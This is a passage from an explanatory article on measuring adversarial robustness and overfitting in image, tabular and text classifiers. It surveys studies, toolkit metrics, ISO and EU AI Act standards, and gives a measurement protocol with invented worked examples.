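The generator that chose the shortest shift failed this check, as did two that shifted images at random. The length of the shortest successful shift is the adversarial distance for an attacker who can only shift images. Both adversarial generators fool the model on exactly the same images and differ only in where they move them, which changes the weights. The generator that seeks the most confident error tends to move many images onto the same adversarial example, which lowers that example's weight. It also moves fewer images onto the original errors. Both effects make the individual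 differences smaller and so lower the threshold, which may partly explain why this generator succeeded.

The results on the test set are weak evidence against overfitting. Werpachowski and colleagues also found no overfitting to the training set when they applied the statistical test to about as many training images as there are test images. By the threshold formula, if the differences vary equally in both sets, 50,000 images would need an average difference about three times as large as the one in the full training set to reach even 95% confidence. Overfitting to the test set is likely to be much milder than overfitting to the training set, since training does not fit the weights to the test images.

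The ResNet-50 result is somewhat more informative because averaging over 120 networks removes much of the noise from random seeds. The researchers note that averaging over even more networks might reveal some overfitting.

### Why centred images are excluded

The final version of the paper excludes MNIST and CIFAR-10 because their images are centred, or nearly so. MNIST's creators centred each digit in its frame, so a shifted digit is much less likely to occur in the data than the original.

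This can make the test indicate overfitting where there is none. Suppose a model classifies every centred digit correctly but misclassifies shifted copies of 20% of them. Its true error rate on centred digits is zero. The shifted copies never occur in the data, so their correct weight is also zero, but the formula can give them weights of up to 1/2. The estimated error rate could then reach 10%, which would produce a false positive with 10,000 test digits.

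The first version of the paper, from March 2019, did report strong evidence of overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test set. The researchers enlarged the images to make room for shifts and trained a VGG-like network 1,250 times. Tests on single networks were inconclusive, with an average p-value of 0.56, but a test that averaged over all 1,250 networks gave a p-value of 0.028. Four versions of Wide ResNet gave p-values between 0.014 and 0.033.

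As a control, they tested the VGG-like networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 images collected in the same way, and got a p-value of 0.70. Random subsets of the original test set of that size gave similar values, so the result was inconclusive. Pavlitskaya and colleagues note that the final version left out the CIFAR-10 claim. The low p-values could reflect centring instead of overfitting.

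The peer reviewers for NeurIPS (2019) disagreed about the choice of shifts. One considered them too limited and much weaker than standard attacks, and called the work "a bit premature". Another thought they were a good way to keep the perturbed images realistic. A third particularly liked the CIFAR-10 finding.

Stronger attacks could make the test more sensitive, but only if someone can calculate the weights. Pavlitskaya and colleagues measured training-set overfitting with accuracy-drop scores instead. These scores don't estimate the error rate, so they need no weights and can be used with FGSM.

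### Other evidence on test-set overfitting

In theory, if researchers design each new model after seeing the scores of earlier ones on the same test set, the error in the measured score can grow as √(t/N) after t models, where N is the number of test images. The test set could become useless once t exceeds N.

Benchmarks seem to have held up much better than this. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell by up to 15%, but the ranking of models stayed much the same. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), newer models kept their advantage on the new images, even though their designers had more time to adapt to the old ones. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, add that accuracy fell by a similar amount for models that predate ImageNet and so can't have overfitted its test set. Harder images therefore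 explain most of the drop better than overfitting does.

Arora and Zhang also calculate an upper limit on overfitting. They ask how many bits it would take to describe a model's design and training to an expert who knows everything discovered before the test set existed, and nothing since. At most 2^k models have a description of k bits, so if k is small, it is unlikely that any of them fits the test set much better than it fits new data. They estimate 426 bits for ResNet-152, assuming the expert already knows AlexNet. ResNet-152's measured error rate is 4.5%, counting an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's top five. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is at most 7.4%, which rules out severe overfitting but still allows a moderate amount, up to 2.9 percentage points.

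One proposed explanation for why test-set overfitting is mild is that different models make similar predictions, which leaves less scope for picking one that scores well by luck. Another, developed in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), is that benchmarks have many classes.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran the most direct experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, such as different learning rates, and chose the best once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same settings in nearly half the runs. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but on the image benchmarks the average gain was only about half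 the standard deviation between repeated runs. The ranking of architectures barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set. But the experiment covers only one round of tuning, not years of test-set reuse by thousands of researchers who build on one another's models.

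## How practitioners use attacks as diagnostics

An adversarial attack finds inputs on which a model fails. An engineer choosing, buying or approving a model can count these inputs, inspect them or compare them between models without first settling whether adversarial distance measures overfitting.

### Choosing between models of similar accuracy

Medical image sets are often small, so large networks may memorise them, and several networks may score about the same on the test set. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, used attacks to tell such networks apart. Three networks sorted photographs of skin lesions into ten classes, and three others outlined structures in brain scans. The researchers generated the attack images using separately trained networks. As a control, they added random noise that left the images about as similar to the originals as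 the attacks did.

The table shows accuracy for skin lesions and the Dice score for brain scans. The Dice score measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap (1 is perfect).

| Task | Network | Original images | Random noise | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Inception-v3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| Skin lesions | Inception-v4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| Skin lesions | MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% |
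| Brain scans | SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| Brain scans | U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| Brain scans | DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

On the original images, Inception-v4 beat MobileNet by one point, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 650 test images. Under attack, Inception-v4 led by seven points, and Paschali and colleagues strongly prefer it. U-Net and DenseNet performed almost equally on the original scans, but DenseNet did far better under attack.

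The noise control helps explain these differences. MobileNet lost 15 points to noise alone, well over half of what it lost to attacks. This means much of its weakness is to disturbance of any kind. U-Net lost 0.10 to noise and 0.41 to attacks, so it is mainly vulnerable to worst-case changes.

Paschali and colleagues also highlight Inception-v3, which lost only seven points of accuracy under attack. But it started ten points lower than Inception-v4 and ended less than one point higher. Comparing models by the drop alone favours those that start with lower accuracy.

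The average also depends on the mix of attacks. FGSM images cut Inception-v4's accuracy to between 41% and 45%, whereas DeepFool images left it at 70% or more. DeepFool stops just past the boundary of the network it attacks, so its images often fail to cross another network's boundary. These results rank the networks by how well they classify images made to fool other networks. They do not measure adversarial distance, because a direct attack on each network would probably have found much smaller perturbations.

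Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) adapted AutoAttack to three-dimensional medical scans in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*. They criticised earlier studies of such scans for covering only specific tasks and limited attacks.

A ranking from one hospital may not hold at another. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* does not test this, because it includes no images from a second hospital. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks kept high accuracy on tissue images from a hospital not in their training data, but certified robustness was lower there. A hospital that relies on a robustness figure therefore needs to measure it on its own images.

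### Finding fragile inputs and features

An attack that changes only the most influential pixels can show what a decision depends on. For one photograph of a malignant melanoma, Paschali and colleagues found that DeepFool and a saliency-map attack, which picks out influential pixels, mostly altered the lesion. This is reassuring because it suggests the network relied on the lesion, although it still misclassified the altered images. If the changes had clustered on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, the network might have learned to associate rulers with cancer. The researchers could have tested this by removing rulers from held-out photographs and measuring accuracy again. FGSM can't show which pixels matter most because it changes nearly all of them.

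Attacks can also help engineers find mislabelled training data. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with two digits, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's last hidden layer. An engineer can therefore look up the training images nearest to an adversarial example and check their labels. Sanyal and colleagues had added the wrong labels deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors this method would find in an ordinary data set.

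### Testing a supplier's model through queries

A customer who can query a supplier's model but can't see its weights can still find an upper bound on its adversarial distance. Suppose the model gives different labels to two photographs that are 40 apart in L2. The customer queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. After twelve queries, the customer has located a point where the label changes to within 0.01. The Boundary Attack then takes small random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the first photograph.

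If the model also returns scores, the customer can estimate its gradient by raising and lowering each feature slightly. That takes two queries per feature, or about 300,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so practical attacks sample random directions or patches instead. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a 2024 report from the European standards body ETSI, lists several such methods, including Square Attack and rotations and shifts.

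RBC Borealis, the research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, describes a tool it built for this purpose as part of a model validation platform. The tool treats any model as a black box, regardless of the software used to develop it. This account comes from the tool's developer, so it documents the practice but is not independent evidence that the tool works.

Gradient masking doesn't affect query attacks. They also test the whole service, including any resizing or compression before the image reaches the model. But a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the supplier limits the number of queries.

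A customer usually lacks the supplier's training data and so can't calculate the generalisation gap. But if the supplier hasn't seen the customer's own labelled data, those data provide a direct test of accuracy that no attack can replace.

### What toolkits report as robustness

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module, part of a widely used open-source library, offers several quantities that users could all describe as robustness.

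| Metric | What it computes | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical robustness | average size of the perturbations that one chosen attack needs | rough upper estimate of adversarial distance |
| CLEVER | distance estimated from sampled gradients | estimate of a lower bound, not a certificate |
| Tree verification | average distance bound for decision-tree models | certificate |
| Loss sensitivity | average size of the loss gradient | steepness, not distance |

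"Empirical robustness" needs the most care. The toolbox divides each perturbation's norm by the norm of the input and averages only over inputs on which the attack succeeded. Suppose an attack fools one model on every image, with an average relative perturbation of 2%, and another on only a tenth of the images, with an average of 1%. The first model scores as more robust, although the second withstood the attack on 90% of the images. The toolbox also uses the attack's own norm if it has one and L2 otherwise, so two teams can report the same metric in different norms.

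The module also includes two privacy metrics that come closer to testing for memorisation. One compares a model's outputs with those of a model trained without a particular record. A large difference means the record strongly affected the model, whatever the model's adversarial distances.

Other toolkits use similar names for different quantities. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics* page defines robust performance over all inputs and adversarial performance over only those that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack fools it on 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 40% and its adversarial accuracy is 50%. The page suggests comparing either figure with clean accuracy, but comparing adversarial accuracy with clean accuracy can mislead. A model that the attack never fools would have 80% clean accuracy and 100% adversarial accuracy,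 so its performance would appear to improve under attack. Holistic AI's *Metrics* page also uses the terms "adversarial accuracy" and "empirical robustness", so evaluators should report the formula along with the name.

### Distances for tabular data

The pixels of an image share one scale, but the columns of a table may hold euros, years and counts. In an invented example, a bank approves a loan when this score is positive:

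0.1 × income in thousands of euros − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.05 × age − 4.2

An applicant aged 36 with an income of €30,000 and two missed payments scores −0.4, so the bank refuses the application. The table shows how much each feature would have to change, on its own, for the bank to approve it. The standard deviations, also invented, are €10,000 for income, 4 for missed payments and 16 years for age.

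| Feature | Change needed | In standard deviations | Can the applicant manipulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | just over €4,000 more | 0.40 | yes, by overstating it |
| Missed payments | one fewer | 0.25 | no |
| Age | just over 8 years more | 0.50 | no |

If the features are measured in thousands of euros, missed payments and years, the smallest change that gets the applicant approved is one missed payment. If the bank instead records income in hundreds of thousands of euros, the income change becomes the smallest, at 0.04. Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation removes this dependence on units, and the change to the payment record is then the smallest. But the applicant can't alter that record, so the distance that matters for fraud is 0.40.

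A general definition gives each feature j a cost cⱼ per unit of change:

distance = min Σ cⱼ|rⱼ|  subject to a changed decision and a possible record x + r

The second condition rules out impossible inputs, such as half a missed payment or a total that doesn't equal the sum of its parts. The penalty for changing each feature depends on the purpose of the test. A fraud team can set an infinite penalty for changing features that nobody can falsify. A team worried about data errors should let every feature vary and divide each change by that feature's typical error.

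Many models for tabular data are built from decision trees, whose output is piecewise constant. Their gradients are zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and CLEVER don't work on them. Query attacks work, and so does the toolbox's tree verification. The verification applies the same perturbation size to every feature, so it needs scaled data.

### Distances for text

For text, the usual distance is the smallest number of edits that changes the model's decision. The evaluator has to define what counts as one edit. Swapping two neighbouring letters is one edit if the rules allow swaps, but two if they allow only substitutions.

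Text changes in discrete steps, so evaluators can sometimes test every possible small change and measure the distance exactly. A 100-character message has only 99 pairs of neighbouring characters, so if swapping each pair in turn never changes the model's decision, the distance is more than one swap. The number of combinations grows quickly with each additional edit, so evaluators usually have to search selectively. With 25 alternatives for each letter, a 100-letter text has 2,500 single substitutions but about 3.1 million double ones.

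A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes a test from the CheckList method that randomly swaps neighbouring characters and records whether the output changes. This measures average sensitivity to typing errors. If 3 of 99 possible swaps change the decision, a random swap changes it only about 3% of the time, but the adversarial distance is one swap.

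Even a small edit can change a text's meaning. If "not" is deleted from "the food was not good", a sentiment classifier should change its answer. Evaluators therefore have to restrict the edits to those that preserve the correct label, or have people check the results. The ISO draft also describes a test in which adding a positive phrase to a text may raise a classifier's confidence that the text is positive, but should not noticeably lower it.

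### Standards and the EU AI Act

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives an overview of methods. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network. Part 3, the draft with the typing test, covers statistical methods. ISO lists it as under development, and voting on it had closed by 28 April 2026.

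The draft requires organisations to describe the conditions in which a system will operate and the perturbations it should withstand, and to set and justify pass thresholds before testing. It sets no minimum adversarial distance. To test adversarial robustness, it suggests using methods such as FGSM or PGD to measure the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. This gives only one point on the curve of robustness against perturbation size, and a model tested with FGSM alone could pass because of gradient masking.

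The draft also discusses methods like CLEVER that estimate a lower bound on the adversarial distance, but recommends them only for comparing models, not as an absolute assessment. For overfitting, it points to a different test, in which developers retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one data point each time. Results that vary widely with the omitted point suggest that the model may be overfitting to particular examples.

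In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers resilience to errors and faults, while paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks and requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article prescribes no robustness metric or threshold. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that this gives providers little concrete guidance on how to show that they comply.

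As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The regulation left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

Those standards are still in preparation. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft from May 2026, supports paragraph 5. It has clauses on adversarial testing, what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, but offers no guarantee against all attacks. A separate European standard on robustness is at an earlier stage. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. A provider testing a model now therefore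 has to choose its own metric and threshold, and explain the choice.

### A measurement protocol

The following steps would make a comparison of two or more models hard to misread.

1. Decide before testing which perturbations matter, and what result would change the decision. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the perturbation size at which the preferred model wins.
2. Use the same norm, pixel scale and preprocessing for every model. Apply the perturbation at the same stage, for instance before resizing, and check that it survives saving the image. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so rounding can erase changes smaller than half a level.
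3. Draw one random sample from the training data and one from held-out data that nobody used to tune or choose the models. Count misclassified inputs as having a distance of zero.
4. Run several strong minimum-norm attacks with random restarts, and at least one attack that needs no gradients. Keep the smallest successful perturbation for each input.
5. Double the number of attack steps on a subset. If the distances still fall noticeably, the attacks were too weak.
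6. Train each model from at least five random seeds and report the spread. A buyer with only one copy can draw conclusions only about that copy.
7. As a control, add random noise of the same size to the same inputs.
8. Plot the whole curve for both samples, and look at the inputs with the smallest distances.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A factory has to choose between two models, A and B, that recognise machine parts in photographs. Its engineers follow the protocol with 1,000 training photographs and 1,000 held-out ones. The table shows the share of photographs still classified correctly under L-infinity attacks, averaged over five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds is at most two percentage points.

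| Perturbation size | A, training | A, held-out | B, training | B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| 1/255 | 97% | 86% | 77% | 74% |
| 2/255 | 82% | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 26% | 20% | 45% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 20% |

With random changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, both models classify 89% of the held-out photographs correctly.

The two held-out curves cross between 2/255 and 4/255. If we join the points with straight lines and count distances above 8/255 as 8/255, the mean distance is about 3.0/255 for A and 3.8/255 for B. Despite B's larger mean, attacks of 1/255 fool it on 16% of the photographs, compared with only 4% for A. Only A would pass if the factory had required a drop of less than 25 points at 2/255, and only B would pass if it had required a drop of less than 50 points at 4/255.

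The first row gives the generalisation gap, which is nine points for A and two for B. An engineer who took small distances as a sign of overfitting would suspect B after testing at 1/255 and A after testing at 8/255. The gap alone is enough to tell which model overfits more, without running an attack. A's larger gap doesn't make it the worse model on new data, since both classify 90% of the held-out photographs correctly.

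| Question | What the numbers permit | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is harder to attack? | A up to 2/255 and B from 4/255, against the attacks used | stronger attacks, or certificates if the factory needs a guarantee |
| Why does A have the larger gap? | no conclusion | retraining A with more data or stronger regularisation |
| Is the 90% accuracy reliable? | yes, within about two points, if nobody used the held-out photographs to choose a model | fresh photographs from the same production line |
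| Will the models cope with a noisy camera? | probably, if its noise resembles the noise tested | photographs from that camera |
| Will they work in another factory? | no conclusion | labelled photographs from that factory |
| Do they recognise the parts or the background? | no conclusion | the same parts photographed on different backgrounds |

Suppose the engineers then take 1,000 new photographs on the same line, and A gets 84% right while B gets 89%. Chance would not normally produce a five-point difference. Harder photographs or test-set overfitting could explain A's drop. Either way, B is now the better choice for ordinary use, and A's advantage at 1/255 matters only if the factory expects someone to tamper with its images.
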